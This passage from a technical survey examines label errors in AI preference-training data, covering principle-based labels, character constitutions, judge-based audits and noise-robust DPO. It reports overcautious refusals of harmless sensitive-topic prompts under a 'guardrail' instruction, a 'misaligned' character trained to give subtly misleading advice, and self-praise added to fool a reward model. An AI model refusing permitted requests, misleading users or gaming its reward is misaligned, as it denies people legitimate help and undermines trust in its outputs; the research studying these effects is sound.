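A model can also take a principle too far. After too much reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues' models answered some provocative prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A judge produced the harmlessness labels for that training, so constructed labels weren't the cause. But a rewriter that follows the same principles could exaggerate in the same way, and its exaggerations would always be in the chosen response.

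### When principles disagree

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, trained a reward model that reads a list of principles along with the prompt and the response. Its score therefore depends on which principles the developer supplies. They made the training data in four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. The same model judges them under each principle separately. The score for a principle is the log probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B, averaged over both orders of presentation.
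3. A random selection of principles goes into the training example, some of them in a negated form.
4. The principle with the largest difference in score decides the label.

For instance, the principle called Concise might favour A by 0.9 while a principle about ethics favours B by 0.2, so A is chosen. If the example contains the negated form of Concise, the preference should flip to B. The original comparison is a judgment, but the flipped label is constructed from the negation without a new comparison.

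Flipping the label is only right if the negated principle is the exact opposite of the original, and for Concise it isn't. The original principle is to address the task briefly, while the negation is to avoid addressing it. Suppose response A is "six minutes" followed by four paragraphs on the history of eggs, and response B is only "It depends how you like your eggs." A model might judge B more concise. Flipping that label would make A the better example of avoiding the question, although A answers it and B doesn't.

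A label that favours an evasive response does no harm in SALMON, because the reward model's input includes the principle that called for evasion. In ordinary preference training, the pair doesn't include the principle behind the label, so the model learns only that the evasive response is better.

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the choice of principles matters by giving the reward model different principles and testing it on pairs with human labels. The figures are the percentages of pairs on which the model agreed with the human label. For the last column, they tried to fool the model by adding a sentence of self-praise to helpfulness pairs.

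| Principles supplied | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Harmlessness | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Prohibitions, such as not commenting on one's own response | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness principles gained 7 points on the harmlessness pairs and lost 13 on the helpfulness pairs. So a developer who ranked answers to ordinary questions with a harmlessness principle would get more wrong labels than with a helpfulness principle. The prohibitions worked very well against self-praise, and Sun and colleagues credit the negated principles in the training data with teaching the reward model to follow them.

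In a handpicked example, the user asks a question that rests on a racist stereotype. Of 64 responses, the one chosen using the helpfulness principles objects to the generalisation and then explains why anybody might seem irritable. The one chosen using the harmlessness principles opens by refusing to answer. Neither response is harmful. Bai and colleagues told their human raters to prefer engagement to evasion in such cases, so raters following those instructions would have ranked the refusal lower.

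### A teacher with a constitution

The principles can also describe a personality. For *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a prompt in character. The student, a smaller model with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, answers the same prompt without the constitution. The student is then trained with DPO, using the teacher's response as the chosen one and its own as the rejected one.

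The teacher's instructions forbid it to disclose its character traits or add disclaimers. This guards against wording in the chosen responses that reveals their label, such as the "10-score answer" phrases that Xu, Liu and colleagues had to remove.

The two responses differ in more than the constitution, because different models wrote them. If the teacher's answer is better, the reason could be the teacher's character or its greater ability. Having one model answer with and without the constitution would isolate the effect of character, but would lose the benefit of a stronger teacher.

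"Chosen" here means closer to the desired character, which may not be better for the user. Maiya and colleagues tested this with a misaligned character whose constitution calls for advice that sounds helpful but misleads. Many of its chosen responses were subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions. The table gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The trained models had also gone through a second training stage, SFT on text they wrote about themselves and in conversation with themselves.

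| Character | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.4 | 45.9 | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Flourishing | 64.1 | 42.9 | 74.2 | 47.9 |
| Loving | 65.3 | 45.4 | 74.4 | 47.4 |
| Misaligned | 53.9 | 34.1 | 73.5 | 35.6 |

The misaligned labels followed the constitution, but many of them ranked the less correct response higher. Llama's MMLU score fell by 13.5 points while Qwen's hardly changed, so the damage depends on the student model as well as the labels.

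Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with both benevolent characters, so Maiya and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that only the misaligned character caused notable losses. The same two Qwen models gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A well-meant constitution can evidently change abilities that none of its principles mention.

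### An instruction to refuse

Lyu and Rahmani's experiment shows what happens to an overcautious response when the label doesn't come from the instruction behind it. Qwen3.5-9B answered 3,020 prompts under three instructions:

- Direct: answer the request completely.
- Cautious: refuse politely if the request could cause harm, and otherwise help.
- Guardrail: decline anything that touches on a sensitive area, such as chemistry, drugs or mental health, even if the request seems harmless.

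Llama-3.3-70B then recorded simple facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wanted a method, and whether the response was a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turned these facts into verdicts. For example, refusing a request on an ordinary topic counts as an unjustified refusal, and giving substantive help with a method on a sensitive topic counts as harmful compliance. The better response was the one whose verdict placed higher in a fixed ranking.

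The final dataset has 465 pairs. The guardrail response is rejected in 346 and chosen in 75, and the other 44 pairs compare a direct response with a cautious one. A rule that more caution is always better would have contradicted 82 percent of the labels on the guardrail pairs, and a rule that the guardrail response is always worse would have contradicted the other 18 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers selected the pairs. They began with 1,247 pairs, all on prompts for which both the rules and a model judge had produced a preference. They sorted the pairs by verdict and, for each combination of verdicts, kept no more pairs than the judge had produced. The judge had produced only 31 pairs in which a justified refusal beat harmful compliance, so they dropped 225 of the 256 such pairs that the rules had produced.

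| Type of pair | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| An answer beats a refusal | 840 | 439 |
| A refusal beats an answer | 360 | 31 |
| Two answers or two refusals | 47 | 11 |

Refusals won 30 percent of their comparisons with answers before the selection and 7 percent after it. Lyu and Rahmani then had Llama read each prompt again without the response, because it had sometimes interpreted the same prompt differently for the two responses. This reversed 65 labels and removed 16 pairs, after which refusals won 90 of the 465 pairs, or 19 percent. A third of the original prompts came from collections of harmful requests, but only 73 of the final pairs did.

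The count of 346 to 75 shows that neither fixed label would match the rules, even in a dataset where most prompts are harmless. But a developer can't use it to estimate how often a guardrail response is worse in general.

The rules can also mislabel responses. They don't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative, so a response that steers the user towards something harmless can count as harmful compliance. The facts Llama extracted are uncertain too. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and in 43 of them Llama identified a request for step-by-step instructions where the annotators' most common answer was that there was none. Nobody checked Llama's facts about the responses. When GLM-4.5-Air's facts about the prompts replaced Llama's, 46 of the 465 labels reversed.

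The rules also leave out some of the most relevant cases. The painkiller question concerns drugs, a sensitive topic, but it doesn't ask for a method and has no educational, historical or fictional framing. No rule covers answering or refusing such a question, so the pair would get no label and drop out of the dataset.

Changing the 65 labels had a measurable effect in training. Gemma-4-12B refused 45.2 percent of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. DPO on the 465 pairs lowered this to 40.8 percent, but only to 43.8 percent when the 65 labels were switched back. The refusal rate on toxic prompts was nearly the same with either set of labels.

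### When experts write the better response

Having experts read the responses is a more careful way to apply written principles. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) did this for a framework based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven experts spent about a year asking several models questions and rating their answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one answer was unacceptable, an expert wrote a better one, edited a model's answer or approved one unchanged. Unacceptable answers became the rejected responses.

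The rejections are therefore judgments. Experts could recognise that a principle left room for disagreement, and they dropped some questions they couldn't agree on. A rewriter with a list of principles has no comparable check.

But an expert wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs, or 91 percent, while every rejected response came from a model. In the other 9 percent, models wrote both. Somebody who always picked the expert's response, and tossed a coin when there wasn't one, would get the label right in

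$$0.91 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.09 = 0.955$$

or about 95.5 percent of pairs, without considering the framework at all. A judged label can thus be almost as predictable from the author as a constructed one.

A model in training is given only the text, so it can use this shortcut only to the extent that the text reveals its authorship. Some of the expert responses are lightly edited model text, which makes them harder to recognise. A language model also corrected the grammar and style of the finished expert responses. This may have hidden some signs of human writing, but if the rejected responses weren't corrected in the same way, it may also have added a new sign that distinguishes the expert responses.

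The training results don't settle whether the models learned the principles or learned to recognize who wrote a response. Sencar and colleagues compared a model trained with SFT on the experts' responses to one also trained on the preference pairs. Three senior experts preferred the second model in 28.0 percent of judgments and the first in 20.9 percent, and called the rest ties or failures of both. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the new pairs made up less than 3 percent of the preference data used in training. The experts' agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.036, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The three had led the work of turning the framework into guidelines, but they often disagreed about which of two similar responses followed it better.

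## How can one find out how often the label is wrong?

To check a label, a developer must compare it with a more trustworthy verdict. Even experts may not provide one, as the disagreements over the Islamic framework showed. The main options are people who reread a sample of the pairs, an answer key, a model judge, and a reward model trained on the pairs. People and answer keys give the most direct evidence, but rereading is slow and most prompts have no key. Many published error rates for constructed labels therefore come from a judge. These rates can be very inaccurate if the judge makes mistakes or cannot record a tie.

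### Rereading a sample

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) audited 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Three members of their laboratory reread every pair and judged whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. Because people gave the original labels, the audit doesn't provide an error rate for constructed ones, but it shows what such an audit involves.

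A majority of the three readers preferred the rejected response in 25 percent of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25 percent. All three gave different verdicts in under 5 percent. So the readers confirmed the original label in at most about half of the pairs.

In one reversed pair, the user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Such clear mistakes explained only 2 percent of the cases in which the readers disagreed with each other. In 94 percent, the question was subjective, or the readers applied different criteria or differed in how strict they were. A single reader would have recorded many of these as errors, although there may be no right answer.

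The sample is also small. With 160 pairs, the 25 percent figure has a margin of error of about seven points. A developer who expects an error rate near 10 percent and wants to measure it to within two points needs people to read about 860 pairs.

The share of ties depends partly on how one asks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people treated 30.9 percent of pairs as equal when they compared the two responses directly, and 40.8 percent when they rated each response separately. For GPT-3.5, the shares were 47.1 and 57.4 percent. GPT-3.5 rated a large fraction of responses 5 or 6, which made equal ratings common.

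*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that how assertive a text sounds affects how many factual errors people see in it. If the larger model in a pair writes more confidently, human auditors could miss some of its mistakes, so they should check facts instead of only saying which response they prefer.

### Checking against a known answer

If a question has a known answer, a program can count how often only the smaller model gets it right. Benchmark scores alone don't show this. For example, the GSM8K scores of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B are consistent with any share of wrongly labeled pairs from zero to 22.3 percent. Comparing the two models' answers to each problem would give the exact share, if only the final answer counts. But the error rate on mathematics is weak evidence of the error rate on the chat prompts in the same dataset.

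Simulated robots also provide known answers, because the simulator computes the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with this reward on two datasets in which a robot hand handles a pen. The human labels contradicted the reward in 60 percent of cases on one dataset and 55 percent on the other. Carelessness alone would give at most 50 percent, so people were probably judging something that the reward doesn't measure, in which case the reward is the wrong standard for checking their labels.

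### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

For most prompts, a model judge is the practical choice. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, put the cost of having GPT-4o score the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic-HH at about $350. But the judge can be wrong, so the share of labels it agrees with isn't the share that are right.

Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the probability that the judge is right, and $A$ the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the label. Suppose that there are no ties and that the judge is equally accurate whether or not the label is right. With only two responses to choose from, the judge and the label agree if both are right or both are wrong:

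$$A = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

The right-hand side equals $p(2a-1) + 1 - a$, so for any judge that does better than chance

$$p = \frac{A + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

In the test by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of the size heuristic's labels. If GPT-4o were right 90 percent of the time, the share of correct labels would be 0.705/0.8, or about 88 percent. This is higher than 80.5 percent because some of the disagreements would be GPT-4o's mistakes.

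Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 percent of the time. Using 0.65 as the judge's accuracy gives the impossible result that 152 percent of the labels were right (0.455/0.3). Even if every label were right, a judge with that accuracy would agree with only 65 percent of them.

A judge's rate of agreement with people can differ from its accuracy, because people make mistakes too. If an annotator picks the better response 70 percent of the time, a judge picks it 87.5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 65 percent of pairs. With a judge accuracy of 87.5 percent, the formula gives 91 percent correct labels. The reported 65 percent agreement also comes from an older judge and different pairs. Judges are more accurate when the quality gap between responses is wide, so a judge's accuracy on one dataset may not hold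 on another.

### When the judge and the label fail together

Easy pairs also make the formula inaccurate within a single dataset, because the judge and the label tend to be right on the same pairs. Suppose that both are always right on the easiest 60 percent of pairs, and that each is independently right half the time on the other 40 percent. The judge and the label are then each right on 80 percent of pairs, and they agree on 80 percent. The formula gives $p = 1$, although a fifth of the labels are wrong.

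Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general correction from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen. Applied to preference labels, it needs two numbers in place of $a$. One is $q_1$, the probability that the judge agrees with a right label, and the other is $q_0$, the probability that it disagrees with a wrong one:

$$p = \frac{A + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

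If $q_0$ and $q_1$ both equal $a$, this formula reduces to the simpler one. In the example with easy pairs, $q_1$ is 0.875 and $q_0$ is 0.5, which gives the true share of 80 percent.

The two numbers can also differ because the judge likes the chosen generator's style. Suppose the judge agrees with 95 percent of the right labels but notices only 60 percent of the wrong ones. An agreement of 80.5 percent would then mean that about 74 percent of the labels were right. The same agreement can mean that 88 percent or 74 percent of the labels were right, depending on how the judge's mistakes relate to the label's.

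To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, a developer needs pairs that both people and the judge have assessed, including enough pairs with wrong labels. If 12 percent of labels are wrong, people have to read about 830 pairs to find 100 wrong ones. Their assessments of those pairs are already enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, so the judge adds little. It adds more if the developer can reuse the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ for other datasets, but that requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them, which is doubtful if the generators change.

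A weak judge also makes the estimate unstable, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes to the small denominator. In the simpler formula, a one-point error in the measured agreement changes the estimate by 1.25 points if the judge is right 90 percent of the time, and by 3.3 points if it is right 65 percent of the time.

Running the judge again doesn't test its accuracy. Lyu and Rahmani cite two judges in commercial use that repeat their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favour a response because of its position. Lyu and Rahmani's own labels are perfectly repeatable, since a program can recompute them from the stored facts, but a wrong fact produces the same wrong label every time. Missing verdicts can also distort an audit. Llama failed to return usable facts for eight of their 200 human-annotated prompts, and all eight were harmful prompts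 about self-harm.

### Intel's Orca pairs

Intel's well-known `orca_dpo_pairs` dataset ranks responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 above those of a weaker model in all 12,859 pairs. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software maker Argilla, starts from the suspicion that the stronger model doesn't always write the better response.

Argilla put the two responses in each pair in random order and asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate both and explain its ratings. If the rejected response had the higher rating, a program swapped the labels. It marked the pair as a tie if the ratings were equal or missing. The tutorial gives rounded counts of ties and swaps, and subtracting these from the total gives the approximate number of pairs in which the chosen response was rated higher.

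| GPT-4 Turbo's verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen response is better | about 6,900 | 53% |
| Tie | about 4,000 | 31% |
| The rejected response is better | about 2,000 | 16% |

The judge confirmed only a little over half of the labels. Even that share may be too high, because a judge from the GPT family might favour responses from other GPT models. The random order stops the judge's position bias from consistently helping one generator, but the judge read each pair only once, so the bias could still decide a close pair.

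Argilla then dropped the ties, the pairs whose better response scored below 8, and the prompts that closely matched GSM8K's training questions. That left 5,922 pairs, or 46 percent of the original dataset. Argilla reports that a model trained on them did better than the same model trained on all the original pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting labels, because the filters also removed about 2,900 pairs that weren't ties.

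### Why ties need their own count

The Orca counts give a label error rate of 16 percent if ties count as correct, 23 percent if ties are left out, and 47 percent if ties count as wrong. A developer also needs to know whether a dataset's problem is reversed pairs or ties, since swapping the labels can repair a reversed pair but not a tie.

A judge that has to pick a winner hides the difference. Let $r$ be the share of reversed pairs and $t$ the share of ties, so that $p + r + t = 1$, and suppose the judge agrees with the label on half of the ties. Then

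$$A = pa + r(1-a) + \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p - r = \frac{2A-1}{2a-1}$$

The rate at which a judge agrees with the labels determines only the difference between the percentage of labels that are right and the percentage that are reversed. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time and agrees with 80.5 percent of the labels, that difference is about 76 points. A dataset with 12 percent reversed pairs and no ties would produce this result, and so would one with 24 percent ties and no reversed pairs.

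Judged datasets can also contain hidden ties. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, the chosen and rejected responses sometimes have the same score.

### Removing suspect pairs or swapping their labels

Argilla swapped about 2,000 labels, but some of those swaps were probably mistakes. If GPT-4 Turbo was right on 90 percent of the pairs that weren't ties, whether or not the original label was right, about 750 of the swaps turned a right label into a wrong one. Even an accurate judge wrongly rejects many labels when most of them are right.

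Yeh and Li tested whether it is better to remove suspect pairs or swap their labels. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, whose labels came from people, models or both, and trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset. One method used GPT-4o as the judge. Another used a committee of six public reward models and treated a label as wrong if most of them scored the rejected response higher. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses. The table gives the average scores, which can only be compared within a column.

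| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs worked better than swapping their labels in every comparison, and the committee chose which pairs to remove better than GPT-4o did. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any data. Swapping the labels can't fix a pair with a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already right.

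GPT-4o and the committee mostly disagreed about pairs of similar quality. When both responses gave harmful advice, GPT-4o still tended to prefer one of them, so it kept the pair about half the time. The committee's votes were more often split, so it was more likely to drop the pair.

The scores may favour the committee somewhat, because a reward model produced them and reward models can have similar preferences. Two other scoring models mostly agreed, but they were also reward models. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they can't tell how many wrong labels each method caught or how many correct ones it flagged.

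The share of data that is best to remove isn't a good estimate of the error rate either. Yeh and Li tested a method that drops the pairs in which the chosen response has the smallest lead, according to reward models trained on the same dataset. They tried removing between 10 and 40 percent of the pairs. Removing 30 percent worked best for Anthropic-HH, 20 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40 percent for HelpSteer2, while every cut lowered the score on UltraFeedback.

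### What a model trained on the pairs can reveal

A developer can also train a model on the labels and look for labels that its predictions contradict. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a tool called Cleanlab in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The tool flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39.0 percent of Anthropic-HH and 47.8 percent of SHP, another dataset of human preferences.

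These figures are shares of individual responses, not of reversed pairs. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example, so they count 321,600 examples in Anthropic-HH, twice its number of training pairs. A chosen response that is poor in itself could look mislabelled even if the rejected one is worse.

The method is especially risky for constructed labels because it finds labels that are hard to predict, and a constructed label can be wrong but easy to predict. If the larger model always uses numbered lists, a detector may learn to predict that the response with the list is the chosen one, and so miss pairs in which that response is worse.

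The accuracy of a reward model trained on the pairs has the same weakness if the test pairs come from the same two generators. Checking that no feature predicts the label across the whole dataset doesn't rule this out. Curci and colleagues point out that a bias can cancel out overall and still be present within each subject. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80 percent of mathematics pairs and the shorter one in 80 percent of an equal number of chat pairs, length doesn't predict the label overall, but a model that can tell mathematics from chat can use length to guess 80 percent of the labels correctly.

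Testing the reward model on trusted human labels is better, but it measures what the model learned, not how many training labels were wrong. If 20 percent of the training labels were reversed at random, a reward model with enough data could still learn the right ranking and score close to 100 percent on correct test labels. A model trained on perfect labels could also score poorly if it had too few pairs or if the test prompts were very different from the training prompts. ALMoST's 65.2 percent agreement with human labels therefore doesn't give the error rate of its pairs.

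### Measured rates

The rates below come from different kinds of pairs and different checks, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better labels. A rate of disagreement with a judge or a reward model also includes cases where the judge or model is wrong.

| Method | Pairs | Source of the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | Anthropic-HH (Yeh and colleagues) | People | 25% reversed, another 25% with two bad responses |
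| Human audit | PRMBench (Song and colleagues) | Injected error | Up to 8% failed the check |
| Known reward | Robot hand with a pen (*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*) | People | 55% and 60% contradicted the reward |
| Model judge, ties allowed | Intel's Orca pairs (Argilla) | Stronger model | About 16% reversed, 31% ties |
| Model judge | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B (Geng and colleagues) | Larger model | 19.5% disagreement |
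| Model judge | RMBoost (Shen and colleagues) | Label chosen before writing | About 25% disagreement |
| Reward model trained on human labels | RLCD (Yang and colleagues) | Contrasting prompts | 26–46% disagreement |
| Cleanlab | Five datasets (Pan and colleagues) | People, models or both | 1.4–47.8% of single responses flagged |

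## What do wrong labels do to the trained model?

The harm wrong labels do depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. If the errors are random, a model can still learn the right preferences with 20 or 30 percent of the labels reversed, because right labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of prompt. But if the errors cluster on one kind of prompt, as they tend to with constructed labels, the model can learn the wrong preference there, and adding more pairs labeled the same way won't correct it.

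### Random flips

Suppose that raters would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that chance then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that A ends up as the chosen response is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $q$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$. The preference keeps its direction but gets weaker. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score difference, or margin, of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The table shows the effect of reversing 20 percent of labels.

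| True preference for A | Margin without flips | Margin with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.39 |

The last margin is $\ln 4$ because a $q$ of 0.8 gives odds of four to one. Flipped labels shrink strong preferences more than weak ones but don't change the order.

In DPO the margin includes the factor $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means training has made the chosen response about a million times ($4^{10}$) more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before. So the cap probably doesn't restrict DPO much.

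These figures apply when the model is trained on enough similar pairs for the flipped labels to average out. But many datasets contain each prompt only once, with one label, and a large model can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones.

### Two ways to correct the loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compared two versions of DPO that allow for random flips. Write $m$ for the margin and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

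$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

and the new method, robust DPO, uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, conservative DPO treats every label as 80 percent certain. Its loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of $\ln 4$, and updates reduce any margin above that, so the model gains little by memorising a label. But the flips have already made the labels less certain, and the conservative loss adds to that uncertainty. If everyone prefers A, the flips lower the preference for A from 100 percent to 80, and the conservative loss lowers it again to 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which reduces the margin from 1.39 to 0.75.

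Robust DPO cancels the effect of flipped labels on average. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, its loss is $\frac{4}{3}\ell(m) - \frac{1}{3}\ell(-m)$ if the label is right and $\frac{4}{3}\ell(-m) - \frac{1}{3}\ell(m)$ if it is wrong. Averaging the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 removes $\ell(-m)$ and leaves $\ell(m)$, the loss on a clean label.

In ordinary DPO, the size of each update is proportional to $w$, the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. Conservative DPO replaces $w$ with $w - \varepsilon$, and robust DPO replaces it with $w + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Robust DPO therefore makes larger updates than ordinary DPO on every pair, including those with reversed labels, and relies on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones.

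Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preference labels, and the researchers reversed 40 percent of them at random. The classifier then scored the trained models' reviews from 0 to 1.

| Training on 10,000 pairs | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
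| DPO, 40% flips | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% flips | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flips | 0.99 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction. This fits the calculation above, because with 40 percent flips it reduces a unanimous preference to 52 percent, a margin of just 0.08.

Under the simplifying assumptions of Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same guarantee as it would with no flipped labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many when 20 percent of the labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 percent are. The theory also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate.

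### How fast performance falls

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage from different amounts of noise in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on summaries and on dialogue. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, both to label the training data and to count how often the trained model outscored the model they started from.

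Below 30 percent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random. A likely reason for this pattern is that moderate noise weakens the signal without changing its direction, so the model still learns most of what it could learn from the pairs.

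The researchers tried three kinds of noise. One reversed labels at random, and the other two mostly reversed labels on pairs with similar scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. Making $\beta$ larger, to keep the model closer to its starting point, generally didn't help. Dropping pairs with similar scores helped against the other two kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data, but not against random reversals. However, this filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no developer has access to such a model.

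Newer methods try to identify the reversed pairs during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed. With 20 percent of the labels reversed, its average estimate was 0.47 for the reversed pairs and 0.20 for the others. The estimates for the two groups overlapped a good deal. A reversed pair got a higher estimate than an unaltered one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

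*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, trained on data with flipped labels, beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, with a win rate of 53.4 percent when 10 percent of labels were flipped and 55.1 percent when 30 percent were. Flipping labels can't add information, so the method probably won partly because the original labels, from UltraFeedback, already contained errors. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The win rates also came from a reward model, so the advantage could partly reflect that model's biases.

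### Errors that cluster

Except for the work on individual flip probabilities, this research treats the error rate as the same across a dataset, but the error rate of constructed labels varies by prompt. The size heuristic mislabels pairs where the smaller model does better, as on the jailbreaks that Qwen 2.5 1.5B resisted more often than the 3B model. Labels based on a principle are wrong on prompts the principle doesn't fit, and labels based on an injected error are wrong on steps where the edit does no harm.

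Suppose that 10 percent of labels are wrong on nine tenths of prompts and 70 percent are wrong on the remaining tenth. The overall error rate is only 16 percent. If every pair has a clearly better response, the model learns to prefer it by a margin of 2.20 on most prompts, but learns to prefer the worse response by a margin of 0.85 on the rest. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.16 increases this second margin to 1.35, because it strengthens preferences to compensate for the weakening that random flips would cause. More data with the same error rates strengthens the evidence for both preferences, including the wrong one.

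Xu, Ye and colleagues (*When Human Preferences Flip*, 2026) tested labeling errors that depend on the pair. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length, and reversed the label of every pair whose probability was above a threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and checked how often its implicit scores agreed with the original labels on unaltered test pairs. The table shows the results on HH Golden, a dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions, as in many constructed datasets. All figures are percentages.

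| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| Robust DPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO (the new method) | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

When 40 percent of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO lost 40 points of accuracy, about what one would expect if the model had learned the reversed preference on the pairs the rule picked out. Robust DPO helped somewhat at 10 and 20 percent, but not at 40.

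Flipped labels also made the trained model's responses worse. With no labels flipped, a model trained with ordinary DPO on HH Golden won 87 percent of comparisons with the model it started from. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, it won only 34 percent. On UltraFeedback the drop was smaller and less regular. The win rate was 67 percent with no flips, 56 percent with 20 percent flipped, and 64 percent with 40 percent flipped.

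These results seem to contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that the kind of noise hardly matters, but in Gao's experiments the right label was always at least as likely as the wrong one, even on close pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the rule reversed certain kinds of pairs every time, so wrong labels could outnumber right ones.

While training the language model, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO) also learns, for each pair, the probability $\varepsilon_x$ that its label is flipped. If $\varepsilon_x$ is one half, the pair has no effect, and if it's higher, the update can reverse direction. The test favoured this method because the flips closely followed length and its flip estimator received the lengths as its input.

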